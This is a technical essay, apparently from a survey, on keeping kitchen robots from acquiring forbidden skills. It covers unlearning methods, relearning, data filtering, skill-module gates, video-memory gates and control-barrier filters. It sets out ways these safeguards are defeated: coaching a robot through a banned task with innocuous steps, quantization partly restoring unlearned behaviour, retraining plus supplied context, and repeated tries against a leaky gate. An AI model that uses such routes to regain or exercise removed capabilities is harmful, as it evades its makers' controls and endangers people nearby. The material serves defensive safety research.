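A computer can quickly work out everything a system can reach once someone has written down all the rules, but writing them down for a kitchen is much harder. Twenty skills form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and whether a combination is dangerous can depend on who is in the room. In Spera's framework, an ability is either present or absent, but a robot may succeed at each of six steps 90% of the time and complete the whole sequence only 53% of the time. Long combinations are therefore less reliable than short ones,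 which gives some protection against harms that take many steps but very little against putting one object in the wrong place.

A robot can combine skills without an explicit list. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin et al., 2026) describes a VLA from Physical Intelligence that can carry out new tasks by recombining what it learned in training. A person talked it through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer one step at a time. The researchers can then use recordings of such coaching to train a second model to give the steps, so that the robot can do the task without a human coach. An owner could coach a robot through a forbidden task in the same way, using only instructions that sound like ordinary chores.

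The same model folded a T-shirt on a robot that had never trained on any laundry task, because the model had also learned from other robots. If a maker leaves a skill out of the data for one product, that product may therefore still gain the skill from another product that shares the model.

### Where permitted movements run out

The argument fails for tasks that need a grip, force or tool the robot has not learned to use in any permitted chore. Combining "pick up the knife" with "go to the loaf" does not produce a sawing stroke. Closely related tasks can also differ too much, as folding T-shirts and folding shorts did in *EGOWAM*.

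Even direct demonstrations do not always teach a difficult skill. In *ManiGuard*, the fine-tuned models had 40 demonstrations of every task, yet none safely completed more than 2% of runs in two of the six task groups. One group involved putting an object into a drawer or similar compartment without knocking anything over. The other involved cleaning a dirty container with a sponge and then pouring food into it without touching the food. A robot that cannot learn these tasks from direct demonstrations is unlikely to pick them up as a side effect of clearing the table.

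The table sorts some kitchen tasks by what a robot would still lack after learning ordinary chores. The first three tasks resemble ones in *HazardArena*. The rest of the table is based on a judgement about the movements involved, and nobody appears to have tested that judgement.

| Forbidden task | Permitted chores that come closest | What the robot still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a phone on a lit burner | Putting a pan on the stove | Nothing |
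| Pouring drain cleaner into a mug | Pouring water | Nothing |
| Handing a knife to a child | Loading knives, handing over a towel | Nothing |
| Leaving a towel over a candle | Hanging up a towel | Very little |
| Slicing a loaf | Carrying a knife, scrubbing a pan | Sawing with light pressure while holding the loaf |
| Lighting a match | Putting away a matchbox | A fine pinch and a quick, controlled strike |
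| Opening an oyster | Washing shellfish | A special knife, a firm hold and a forceful twist |

Leaving out demonstrations does very little to prevent the first four tasks. They are forbidden because of the object, the place or the person involved, so a restriction has to depend on those. Leaving out demonstrations does hinder the last three tasks, because the robot would need a video, further training or a lot of practice to do them.

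Slicing bread requires sawing, a skill the robot lacks, but carrying a blade towards someone requires only permitted skills. The lack of a sawing skill therefore helps to enforce a rule against slicing, but not a rule against having a blade near people.

Tasks can also move from the second group to the first as makers permit more chores. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 can peel vegetables without further training for that task. Peeling involves holding food steady and drawing a blade along it with controlled pressure. If a maker allowed peeling but banned slicing, the ban would rely on a much smaller difference between permitted and forbidden tasks than if the robot were only allowed to carry knives.

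## Removing a skill from the model, and whether it stays removed

A maker can leave slicing out of its own recordings, but many makers build on a model that another company has trained. If that model can already slice bread, the kitchen robot's maker has to remove the skill. Unlearning is meant to do this by changing the model's weights. Researchers have shown that it can make a VLA much worse at a chosen behaviour, but they have mostly tested the model before anyone tried to teach it the behaviour again.

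### Training in reverse

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by making the actions in recordings of the unwanted behaviour less likely. This tends to damage other skills, because the model uses many of the same weights for permitted tasks. For example, the weights that help the robot steady a loaf may also help it steady a frying pan.

In *VLA-Forget*, Ranjan and Polyzou (2026) describe a more selective method, which they tested on OpenVLA and a variant of π0. It starts from three sets of recordings. For the kitchen robot, the forget set would show slicing, and the retain set would show permitted chores such as folding towels. The boundary set would contain recordings of permitted tasks that closely resemble those in the forget set, such as carrying a bread knife to the dishwasher. Software finds these recordings by searching for similar scenes and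 instructions.

Training then reduces this total:

$$L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_{\text{feat}} L_{\text{feat}} - \lambda_f L_{\text{forget}} - \lambda_m L_{\text{mismatch}}$$

The first term, $L_{\text{retain}}$, is low when the model still predicts the right actions for the retain set and gives them roughly the same probabilities as the original model did. $L_{\text{feat}}$ is low when the model's internal representation of the retain and boundary images has changed little. The last two terms have minus signs, so training makes them larger. $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the model's error on the forget set, as in gradient ascent. $L_{\text{mismatch}}$ measures how far the model's predictions on that set have moved from the original model's. Increasing it is meant to discourage shallow, easily reversed changes. Each $\lambda$ sets the weight of its term.

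An unwanted behaviour can depend on several parts of the model, so the method edits them in stages. It starts with the visual encoder, which recognises the loaf and the knife. Next comes the projector, which converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. The last stage changes the upper layers of the language model, which choose the action. There, the method picks the layers that matter most for forgetting and least for retaining:

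$$\text{Sig}(l) = \frac{\lVert \nabla_{\theta_l} L_{\text{forget}} \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_{\theta_l} L_{\text{retain}} \rVert + \varepsilon}$$

The top of the fraction measures how strongly the forgetting error responds to changes in layer $l$. The bottom measures the same for the retain error, plus a tiny number to avoid dividing by zero. A layer with values of 6 and 2 scores about 3, while one with 6 and 6 scores about 1, so the method edits the higher-scoring layer. If the model has not forgotten enough, the method also edits the layer with the next highest score.

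The table compares the results for OpenVLA on recordings from real robots. The forgetting score is higher when the model is worse at reproducing the forgotten actions. A safety violation is an attempt in which the robot does something forbidden, such as reaching for the wrong object.

| Method | Forgetting score | Task success | Safety violations | Safety violations after 4-bit quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
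| Gradient ascent | 93 | 40% | 5% | 16% |
| VLA-Forget | 93 | 78% | 5% | 8% |

VLA-Forget and gradient ascent made the model forget equally well, but gradient ascent left it much worse at everything else. The variant of π0 showed the same pattern, succeeding in 75% of tasks after VLA-Forget and 38% after gradient ascent. Although it is selective, VLA-Forget still lowered OpenVLA's accuracy at predicting permitted actions by 21 percentage points, compared with 45 for gradient ascent.

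Ranjan and Polyzou got worse results when they edited only one part of the model, the visual encoder. The robot committed violations in 12% of attempts, and its task success fell to 65%. This supports their view that the unwanted behaviour is spread across the model.

The last column of the table shows whether the behaviour comes back after quantization, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model can run on a smaller computer. This can undo some of the small changes that unlearning made. Quantization tripled violations in the model unlearned with gradient ascent and raised them by three points in the one unlearned with VLA-Forget. A maker that tests the full-precision model but ships a quantized one could therefore miss a partial recovery that happened without anyone teaching the robot anything.

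Ranjan and Polyzou say their method does not provide "certified erasure". They leave open whether it removes the underlying knowledge or mainly suppresses the behaviour, and they do not report trying to teach the behaviour again. Their examples mostly involve acting on the wrong object, such as grasping a red cup when asked for a blue one or reaching towards a person's hand. Breaking the link between an instruction and an object is probably easier than removing a whole movement such as sawing.

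### Starting halfway through

A robot that has been through unlearning may never begin a forbidden task but still be able to finish one. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an ordinary VLA begin a forbidden task in simulation, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack, then handed control to a version that had been through unlearning. Some of these versions did not turn on a stove when they started from the beginning, but did so every time they took over halfway.

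On average across the tasks, the original model finished 99.7% of the attempts it took over. The rate was 50.6% with RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representation of forbidden inputs, 30.9% with the researchers' adaptation of VLA-Forget, and 11.6% when they instead trained the model to return the arm to its resting position, as in the refusals in *HazardArena*.

Gradient ascent did almost as well, at 12.2%, but it made the arm move dangerously. In every attempt, the model sent commands at the limits of what the arm's controller accepts, and in two of the three groups of tasks it moved the object in the gripper by an average of 64 cm. Gradient ascent rewards the model for being wrong about the recorded action without specifying what it should do instead. If this method were used to make a kitchen robot forget how to slice, the robot might swing the knife around.

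The kitchen robot could realistically start a task halfway through. When it carries a dirty bread knife past a loaf, it has already completed the first steps of slicing. A test that always starts with an empty gripper would not show what happens if the owner says "slice the bread" at that moment.

The researchers' own method, SAFI, takes recordings of the forbidden task and replaces every action with a command to keep the arm still and leave the gripper as it is. The model trains on these together with unchanged recordings of permitted tasks. After takeover, it finished the forbidden task in 1.3% of attempts and never dropped anything.

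Success on permitted tasks fell slightly, from 99.2% to 96.9% in one group and from 94.2% to 93.1% in another. When the researchers left out the permitted recordings, success on these tasks fell to zero, because the robot had learned to hold still all the time.

Liu and colleagues tested one type of VLA in simulation, and only on tasks where staying still is safe. Staying still would not be safe if the robot were holding a pan over a flame. The method also needs recordings of the forbidden task, so a maker who wanted to suppress slicing would have to collect demonstrations of it.

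### Removing a mistake

Unlearning can also make a robot better at its job. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) deals with robots that close the gripper on nothing and then carry on as though they were holding the object. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature they selected was tied to one region of the image, such as the gripper or the target object.

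The researchers picked the five features most closely associated with the mistake and the five most closely associated with success. They then trained the model to weaken the first group and strengthen the second. Averaged over two VLAs in simulation, the share of attempts with the mistake fell from 55.0% to 33.5%, and the share that succeeded without it rose from 27.5% to 52.2%. Gradient ascent left the two models with overall success rates of 0% and 5%. On a real arm, the researchers' method raised the rate of success without the mistake by an average of 20 percentage points.

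These results show that fairly precise edits to a VLA are possible, but removing slicing is a harder problem. A robot has no reason to close its gripper on nothing, but it needs many of the movements involved in slicing for other chores. Removing slicing also has to work more reliably, because a ban that failed a third of the time would be useless, whereas cutting a common mistake by two fifths is still an improvement.

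### Teaching the skill again

None of these three studies of robot unlearning appears to test whether the robot can be re-taught the skill that was removed. They measure what the robot does when given an instruction, and sometimes when started halfway through a task, but not what it does after it watches a new video or is fine-tuned again. By the budget definition, they test only the smallest budget.

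The closest evidence comes from skills that a robot lost by accident. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) trained π0 on simulated tasks one after another. The model forgot almost nothing when a reasonable number of examples from earlier tasks were mixed in, but its performance on those tasks dropped sharply when there were very few.

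The researchers then trained on the earlier task again, starting from the part of the model that processes images and language as it was after the loss. The model regained its best earlier performance in about 6% to 11% of the training steps it had originally needed. A much smaller policy with no pretraining usually needed more steps to relearn the task than to learn it the first time.

They also combined parts of the model from before and after the loss to find where the forgetting had happened. Most of it was in the part that processes images and language, with less in the part that produces movements. This suggests that the kitchen robot could stop responding correctly to a loaf but keep most of its sawing motion.

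This experiment is limited as evidence about unlearning in two ways. The researchers used all the original demonstrations for relearning, so they showed that relearning saved training time, but not that it needed fewer demonstrations. They also weren't trying to remove the tasks, and a method designed to erase a skill might damage it more than later training does by accident.

Still, the password-locked language models that Greenblatt and colleagues studied often recovered a suppressed skill from one demonstration. Similarly, in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) found that a few example images could bring back some concepts erased from image generators, and that the erasure methods that best resisted this also badly damaged image quality.

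A maker could check whether its robot had unlearned slicing by comparing it with a similar robot that had never learned to slice. If both needed fifty demonstrations to reach the same success rate, the unlearning would have removed about as much of the skill as it could. If the maker's robot needed only three, most of the skill would still be there.

### Tigers and zebras

Even a robot that passed this test might learn to slice from a video. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) make the equivalent argument about language models. They imagine a model whose knowledge of animals is built from six features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. Something with an ear, an eye and a tail is a cat. A cat that is also big and striped is a tiger. Something big and striped that gallops is a zebra.

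Even if a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger to stop a model from reasoning about tigers, the model still knows what a cat is and still needs "big" and "striped" to understand zebras. A user can write that a certain animal is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. The developer could prevent this by also removing "striped", but then the model would no longer understand zebras.

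The argument has four premises:

1. The best that unlearning can achieve is a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the forbidden knowledge.
2. The forbidden knowledge consists of parts that the model also needs for permitted tasks, so those parts remain.
3. The model can put the parts together if the context explains how.
4. Somebody can supply that explanation.

If these assumptions are true, even perfect unlearning will not stop the model from using the forbidden knowledge. Shumailov and colleagues call the return of this knowledge through the model's context "ununlearning". They conclude that developers also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs, but expect these filters to have limits because the same request can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another.

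The first premise makes the argument strong, because it means a better unlearning method would not solve the problem. The third premise is the most open to doubt, because it describes what language models can usually do, and a developer might be able to train a model that could not do it for one subject.

### From tigers to bread knives

The first premise applies unchanged to robots. A kitchen robot that had perfectly unlearned slicing would be like one that had never trained on it, and the robot in *HOST* learned tasks of that kind from one video.

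The second premise holds for putting a phone on a lit burner, but it may not hold for slicing, which may need a sawing stroke that no permitted chore uses. A maker might then be able to remove that stroke with little effect on the permitted chores, at least until it permitted a chore that needs a similar one.

The third premise is weaker for robots. One sentence can give a language model all the information it needs about the imaginary tiger, but a video of slicing doesn't show how hard to press. This missing information offers less protection if the maker wants to keep a moving blade away from people, since even a bad attempt at slicing involves a moving blade.

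The fourth premise is stronger for robots, because almost any adult can cut a slice of bread in front of a camera, while explaining how to make a weapon takes rare knowledge.

### A model that never learned

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested something very close to the ideal case in the first premise. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data filtered to remove text about biology that might help somebody make a biological weapon, rather than removing the knowledge from finished models. They tested the models with less dangerous questions about related subjects.

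The filter used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. One version removed every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total. Another used a second program to check some of them and put harmless ones back. Neither version noticeably reduced the models' general knowledge.

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which they applied to finished models. Circuit breaking trains a model so that its internal activity in response to forbidden text no longer resembles the original, while its response to other text stays nearly the same.

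| Defence | Retraining on the forbidden subject | Answer supplied in the context | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Held for 10,000 steps | Failed | Failed |
| Circuit breaking | Failed much sooner | Held | Failed |
| Filtering and circuit breaking | Held for 10,000 steps | Held | Failed |

The retraining used about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred training steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not affect the filtered models' ignorance.

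For the context test, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a research summary containing the answer to each. The filtered models used the summaries well, as Shumailov and colleagues would predict, but models with circuit breaking often failed to give the right answer. Combining the two defences protected against retraining alone and against supplied answers alone, but not against retraining followed by a supplied answer.

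A household robot's maker might fine-tune the model on harmless footage from the fleet, which could weaken circuit breaking. The owner can then show the robot a video, which gets around filtering. Neither has to be trying to defeat the restriction.

The strongest result, the resistance to 10,000 steps of retraining, may not carry over to robots. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a shortage of good training material could be a major obstacle to restoring dangerous knowledge. The dataset and tests they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, but one person can make training material for slicing in an afternoon with a few loaves of bread. In the *HOST* comparison, fifty robot demonstrations and a few hours of work were enough for one VLA to succeed at new tasks more than half the time.

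O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It seems to work less well for general tendencies, such as producing offensive text, which a model can show without any special knowledge. By the same reasoning, filtering may work better for sawing, which few household recordings would show, than for gripping and carrying, which appear in nearly all of them.

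The researchers also tried to improve on filtering by training models on false information about the forbidden subject. This did not clearly help, and the models' scores on the test questions often went up. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models more familiar with biology. A maker should therefore be careful about teaching a robot to slice bread badly, since the recordings would still show it loaves, knives and the order of the steps.

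Relearning from context is in one respect a more serious problem for robots than for chatbots. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can look up dangerous information and give it to a chatbot could use that information directly, so the chatbot may add little. The kitchen robot's owner already knows how to slice bread, but the maker wants to prevent a machine from moving a blade in her kitchen, and she cannot make that happen without the robot.

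### When removal also blocks the lesson

Circuit breaking shows that the third premise of the ununlearning argument can fail. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) found in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* that it fails for many unlearning methods, and that the methods' designers had mostly overlooked this.

Researchers took language models that had learned facts about invented authors and removed some of the facts with one of six methods. They then put the missing fact back in the prompt and asked about it. With the smaller model, Gemma-2B-IT, the methods reduced performance on these questions by 15.5% to 100%. The researchers treat this as a defect, since a user might reasonably paste in a document and ask about it, even if the developer had to remove its contents from the model for privacy or copyright reasons. For a robot maker worried about people teaching its robots forbidden skills,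 the same effect would be an advantage.

The methods differed greatly. The table shows average quality scores out of 100 for answers to questions about the removed facts.

| Method | Gemma-2B-IT, from memory | Gemma-2B-IT, fact supplied | Qwen3-8B, from memory | Qwen3-8B, fact supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| NPO | 19 | 81 | 14 | 84 |
| UNDIAL | 39 | 82 | 38 | 97 |

RMU, which scrambles internal representations, almost completely blocked the use of supplied facts, and the models still scored about as well on other subjects as they did after the other two methods. In one example, the model also failed to use the fact when the researchers reworded it or made the model work it out from hints. The block does not seem to depend on recognising an exact sentence, which is encouraging because no two videos of slicing are identical.

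But RMU blocked the facts by making the model produce gibberish. One answer was little more than the syllable "den" repeated. This is harmless on a screen, but a robot that moved in an equivalent way could hurt somebody. RMU also may not block lessons in movements as it does in text, since in tests by Liu and colleagues, the robot trained with it still finished about half of the forbidden tasks it took over.

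Peng and colleagues suggest that the differences come from how each method trains the model. Most methods penalise the model for its old answers, and the damage spreads to any use of the same information. UNDIAL instead trains it on new answers, which preserves more of its other abilities but also more of the old memory. SAFI is similar because it teaches the robot to hold still instead of penalising the old movement. If the same applies to robots, a robot trained with SAFI might remain fairly good at learning the forbidden task from a video.

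The researchers also found a way to restore the use of supplied facts, by adding this term to the total that training reduces:

$$\lambda_c \sum_{y} P_{\text{new}}(y) \ln \frac{P_{\text{new}}(y)}{P_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

Here $y$ is a possible answer to a question when the prompt also supplies the fact, and $P_{\text{new}}(y)$ and $P_{\text{old}}(y)$ are the probabilities that the changed and original models give that answer. The sum is zero when the two models' probabilities match and grows as they diverge. With this term, RMU's scores for supplied facts rose from 0 to 99 on Gemma-2B-IT and from 5 to 97 on Qwen3-8B, while the models still failed to recall the facts from memory. Training can therefore control a model's recall of a fact fairly separately from its ability to use that fact when the prompt supplies it.

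### Blocking a lesson on purpose

The kitchen robot's maker would want the opposite setting, in which the robot cannot use a slicing video even when it has one. Reversing the sign of the extra term would push the robot away from its original response to the video. But like gradient ascent, this would reward any different response, including an erratic one.

A safer design would specify how the robot responds to a video of the removed skill. The maker could combine SAFI with learning from video by training the robot to hold still after each of many videos of people slicing and, in the same training, to follow videos of permitted tasks. There seems to be no published test of this on a robot, so its effectiveness and drawbacks are unknown.

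The existing figures only partly show how much removing a skill harms a robot's other abilities. SAFI lowered success on permitted tasks by one or two percentage points, but the robot had already learned those tasks. The main benefit of a system like *HOST* is that it can learn tasks nobody trained it on. A robot that had learned to hold still after watching videos of slicing might also hold still when its owner showed it how to spread butter or put knives in a new block. To measure this harm, the maker would have to teach the robot a range of new permitted chores from video, including some that involve knives, before and after the change.

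A narrower block would reduce that drawback but leave more gaps. The maker would have to decide which movements and tools to cover, and would face the same difficult cases as when filtering training footage.

The block might also wear off, as circuit breaking did, because a fleet's model may go through many rounds of fine-tuning. The maker could include the slicing videos in every round, much as engineers mix in old examples to keep a robot from forgetting permitted chores. It would also need to test each new version, both by asking it to slice and by showing it a slicing video. If the weights were public, the maker could do neither the retraining nor the testing on copies that other people fine-tuned.

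## Limits enforced outside the learned model

A maker can also limit a robot without changing the model's weights, by controlling which videos enter the demonstration memory, which skills may run, which movements reach the motors, or what the body can physically do. These limits can hold even after the model has learned a forbidden task, such as slicing bread. But each one checks something specific, such as a module's version number or a distance in metres, so it works only if the forbidden task changes what it checks.

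### Skills that come in packages

A skill gate is easiest to build for a robot whose skills come in separate packages, like apps on a phone. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a robot. Its planning program stays fixed, and each skill, such as grasping or placing, is a module that the maker can update separately. Every module has a manifest, a machine-readable label that lists the module's version, its inputs and outputs, the other software it needs, the motors and tools it may use, and how to return to the previous version.

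A new version of a module has to pass four checks. The first is whether the planner can still call the module in the same way. The second is whether the robot's existing rules cover everything the new version could do. The third compares how the old and new versions behave, including how often they succeed, retry, break a rule or act oddly. The fourth is whether the robot could still stop safely and go back to the old version if the new one failed.

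The behaviour check matters because an update can be bad without breaking any rule. Qin and colleagues give the example of a new grasping module that grips 40% harder and skips the optional step of aligning the gripper. The force stays under the robot's hard limit, so the module passes a check on individual movements. But the anomaly rate rises from 5% to 18%, and the procedure for undoing a failed grasp depends on the skipped step.

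A module that passes then runs in an isolated sandbox with added noise and delays. Next it runs in "shadow", where it receives the same live inputs as the old version and computes its own movements, but only the old version controls the arm. If the new version still performs well, the robot activates it, keeps monitoring it, and restores the old version if problems appear.

The researchers tried this on a simulated arm that grasped, aligned and placed objects. Over six rounds they offered it new modules, some deliberately made faulty. The table gives averages for the last round over 15 runs. An unsafe activation means an activated module led to unsafe behaviour.

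| How the robot handled updates | Task success | Unsafe activations | Attempts that broke or nearly broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 65.5% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Installed every update at once | 72.9% | 60% | 28.2% |
| Used the staged checks | 67.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

The staged checks prevented every unsafe activation but kept only about a quarter of the improvement in task success. The size of that loss is uncertain because success varied a lot between runs.

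In a separate screening test, the four checks stopped 18 of 24 faulty modules and let through all 18 good ones. The later stages are meant to catch the faulty modules that get through. Shadow running caught 40% of the problems found before activation, all of which the sandbox had missed. When the researchers disturbed the sensors or motors after activation, going back to the old version restored safe operation in just under 80% of cases, even though the simulator can reset the arm instantly.

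The researchers also designed the faults to match the four checks, which probably makes the results look better than they should. A related experiment gives a better idea of the drawbacks. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) used a gate that accepted a new version only if its average score stayed within 10% of the old one's. It stopped all 12 updates that the researchers had damaged, though the damage was severe enough to make this almost certain. It also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged updates. A separate detector, which restored the old version when performance dropped by more than 15%, caught nine of the 12 damaged updates but missed all three in one run.

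These tests check whether a skill has got worse or a module requests too much. A grasping module that had also learned to slice bread might pass them all, because it would still grasp well and use the same motors. Testers would discover the extra skill only if they gave the robot a knife and a loaf.

A gate can also check each use of a skill instead of each new version. In 1,000 simulated trials, the gate in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during a task, the share of unsafe runs that continued fell from 100% to 22.2%. If a forbidden request had a 3.8% chance of getting through each time, an owner who asked once a day would succeed about 14 times a year.

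### A skill that is not a module

The robot in *HOST* learns from a video without any change to its weights or software, so there is no new version to check at a gate. The maker would have approved one module, perhaps called "follow a demonstration", and every later lesson would be a new input to it. Once that module is on the signed list of chores, the list no longer shows what the robot can do.

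Qin and colleagues consider a similar objection, that a single learned policy may replace separate skill modules. They answer that each new set of weights can go through the same stages as a new module. This answer would cover a model the maker had retrained on breakfast footage, as long as the tests included slicing. It doesn't cover a video shown to a model the maker has already approved.

Their policy check gives the maker one good opportunity to limit the robot, when the maker first installs the video-following module. The check requires the robot's rules to cover the module's possible behaviour, with no high-risk behaviour left out. A module that can follow any video might do almost anything the robot's body allows, so the check, applied honestly, would reject it or send it to a person for approval. A maker that approves it anyway needs another way to control the videos.

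### What a gate on the memory would need

Nobody appears to have published a test of a gate on a robot's demonstration memory, but the design of *HOST* gives a fairly clear idea of what such a test would involve.

The gate would have to cover every way a video can reach the model. *HOST* can follow a fresh video as well as a stored one, so a gate that checks videos only when the robot saves them would miss the fresh ones. The gate should instead check each video where the model receives it, including recordings the robot makes itself and, in a system like *WAM-TTT*, videos that adjust the fast weights.

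A memory gate would have to work out what each video shows. A filter on training footage faces the same problem, but a memory gate handles one video at a time, so it can hold back a doubtful one for a person to review. That is impractical for thousands of hours of fleet recordings.

The gate has to check a video when the robot stores it and again when the robot retrieves it, because a video that is harmless in one scene can be dangerous to follow in another. A clip of someone putting a pan on the stove is fine to store, but the robot might later follow it while holding a phone instead of a pan. The second check therefore has to use the current request and camera images.

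*HOST* would make this second check easier in one way, because it predicts what the robot's cameras will show before it computes any movement. A separate model could inspect the predicted images and stop the robot if they showed a blade on a loaf. But that model would need to judge images well, and the judge in *HazardArena* caught far fewer hazards from images than from words.

The robot could also rehearse a skill from a new video in simulation. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, the tests before activation took about two to five seconds per module in a physics simulator, which would add little to the time that *HOST* takes to acquire a skill. But the simulator would need a model of the owner's kitchen and a loaf that can be sliced. The comparison of old and new behaviour would not help, because a new skill has no earlier version.

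Owners can try again after a rejection. If the gate misses 5% of slicing videos and an owner makes ten different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%, assuming the gate's mistakes are independent. The robot can then reuse that video every morning. A gate should therefore count rejected attempts, and a maker should test it against someone who keeps trying.

New learning would not change the gate's rules, but it could make them outdated. A better model might learn a sawing stroke from a permitted video of someone cutting cardboard, then use it on bread.

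An unwanted skill is easier to trace and remove from the memory than from the weights. *HOST* picks one stored video for each request, so a log could show which video led to an unwanted movement and needs to be deleted.

The maker would still have to decide how strict to be. If it accepted only videos of tasks on an approved list, the robot would lose most of the benefit of learning from its owner. Blocking only a list of banned tasks would keep the robot useful but let it learn any dangerous task the list left out.

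### A limit on distance and speed

A safety filter works on the commands that the policy sends to the arm. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number $h$ that is positive when the robot is within its limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. If the kitchen robot has to keep a knife at least half a metre from people, $h$ can be the distance to the nearest person minus 0.5 metres. In its simplest form, the filter enforces this condition:

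$$\dot{h} + \alpha h \ge 0$$

Here $\dot{h}$ is how fast $h$ is changing, and the gain $\alpha$ sets how quickly the robot may approach the limit. Suppose the knife is 0.8 metres from the owner and the gain is 2 per second. Then $h$ is 0.3 metres, so $\dot{h}$ must be at least −0.6 metres per second, which means the knife may approach a stationary owner at no more than 0.6 metres per second. The highest permitted approach speed falls to 0.2 metres per second at a distance of 0.6 metres, and to zero at half a metre.

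The condition applies whether the robot or the owner changes the distance. If the owner walks towards the knife at 1 metre per second when the knife is 0.8 metres from her, the robot has to back away at 0.4 metres per second or faster. If the distance falls to 0.4 metres, $h$ is −0.1 and the distance has to grow by at least 0.2 metres per second. This works only if the robot measures her speed well and has room to retreat.

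Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, use a filter that changes the policy's command $a$ as little as possible:

$$a_{\mathbb{S}} = \arg\min_{\tilde{a}} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \tilde{a} - a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the barrier condition}$$

The filter sends the arm $\tilde{a}$, the permitted command closest to the original. If the policy commands the arm to move the knife at 0.9 metres per second towards the owner and 0.4 metres per second sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the owner to 0.6 metres per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

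This calculation does not use the model's weights, so the filter treats a movement the same way whether the robot learned it at the factory, from a video or from a recent update. Engineers can prove that a robot will stay within the limit, given assumptions about its sensors and motors.

### Why the filter allows slicing

Suppose the owner is two metres away and the robot starts slicing bread. Then $h$ is 1.5 metres, so the filter lets the knife move towards her at up to 3 metres per second. A sawing stroke is much slower than that, so the filter does nothing. It would also do nothing if the robot were scrubbing a pan at the same counter, because the distance would be the same and the speeds similar.

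The maker could add a rule that keeps the blade away from loaves, but the filter would need to identify the loaf and detect whether the gripper is holding a knife. Huang and colleagues use a learned program to find an obstacle in the camera image, then fit an ellipsoid (a smooth, egg-like shape) around it and another around the gripper. The calculation is reliable only if the program finds the right object. The rule would also stop the robot from carrying a dirty knife close to a loaf on its way to the dishwasher.

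A shape around the gripper may also leave out what the gripper is holding. If a knife sticks out 25 centimetres and the filter measures from the gripper, the tip could be 25 centimetres from a person when the filter registers 50. The maker would have to extend the shape to cover whatever the robot picked up.

A better rule might let the blade touch only the dishwasher rack and the knife block. This would rule out cutting bread, cake and cardboard without listing them. The robot would still need to recognise the knife, but no longer everything a knife can cut.

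### When the filter gets in the way

A filter that prevents accidents can also prevent the robot from completing its task. Huang and colleagues tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on a real arm with two tasks, putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer. An obstacle blocked the direct path, and each model made 20 attempts in each setting. Without a filter, both models hit the obstacle every time. With the filter they never hit it, but π0.5 succeeded in only 5% of attempts at each task and GR00T N1.5 in 40%. The filter had pushed the arm into positions that the demonstrations did not cover, and the models could not recover.

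The researchers then trained the models on the same number of demonstrations with more varied paths. Success with the filter rose to between 65% and 75% when the demonstrators took different routes with nothing in their way, and to between 75% and 90% when they steered around obstacles. The filter was still necessary after this training. When the researchers switched it off for the sponge task, π0.5 avoided a collision in 80% of attempts after the first kind of training and 65% after the second. With unfamiliar obstacles, the figures fell to 50% and 35%.

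This training clearly helps a robot with permitted chores, but it could also help with forbidden ones. A robot that gets lost whenever the filter corrects it will fail at many tasks its maker never wanted it to do. After training with more varied paths, it might finish those tasks while obeying the filter. The distance limit would be just as strong as before, but the maker could no longer rely on the robot getting lost.

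Makers can also be misled by a filter that appears to work perfectly. The filter in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* removed 98% to 100% of violations on five of six simulated tasks, and the robot completed none of the six. The researchers had mistakenly put a forbidden zone in the middle of the workspace, and the filter replaced 75% to 100% of commands with no movement at all. Because they had counted only violations, a robot that stood still got an excellent score. (The lost success is weak evidence by itself, since the robot completed only one of the tasks without the filter, and that one in just 2% of attempts.)

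On the sixth task, which used two arms, the filter removed only 35% of violations because it tracked only one. Qin and colleagues found that the filter's "force limit" was a second limit on commanded speed and never measured contact force. A maker should therefore test that the filter stops the forbidden event, that each limit measures what its name suggests, and that the robot can still do ordinary tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

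### Training safety into the policy instead

One alternative to interrupting the policy is to train it to avoid danger in the first place. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, use a second network, called a safety critic, to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its present situation. Its estimate is based on this value:

$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \ell(s_t)$$

The safety margin $\ell$ is positive in a safe state and negative in an unsafe one, and $\gamma$ gives less weight to later moments. For each policy $\pi$ the robot could follow from state $s$, the formula finds the lowest margin along the way, then takes the highest of these. Suppose one course of action leads to margins of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1, and another to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Without $\gamma$, their lowest margins are −0.1 and 0.2, so the value is 0.2 and the robot can still stay safe. If only the first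 course were available, the state would count as unsafe even though the margin had not yet turned negative.

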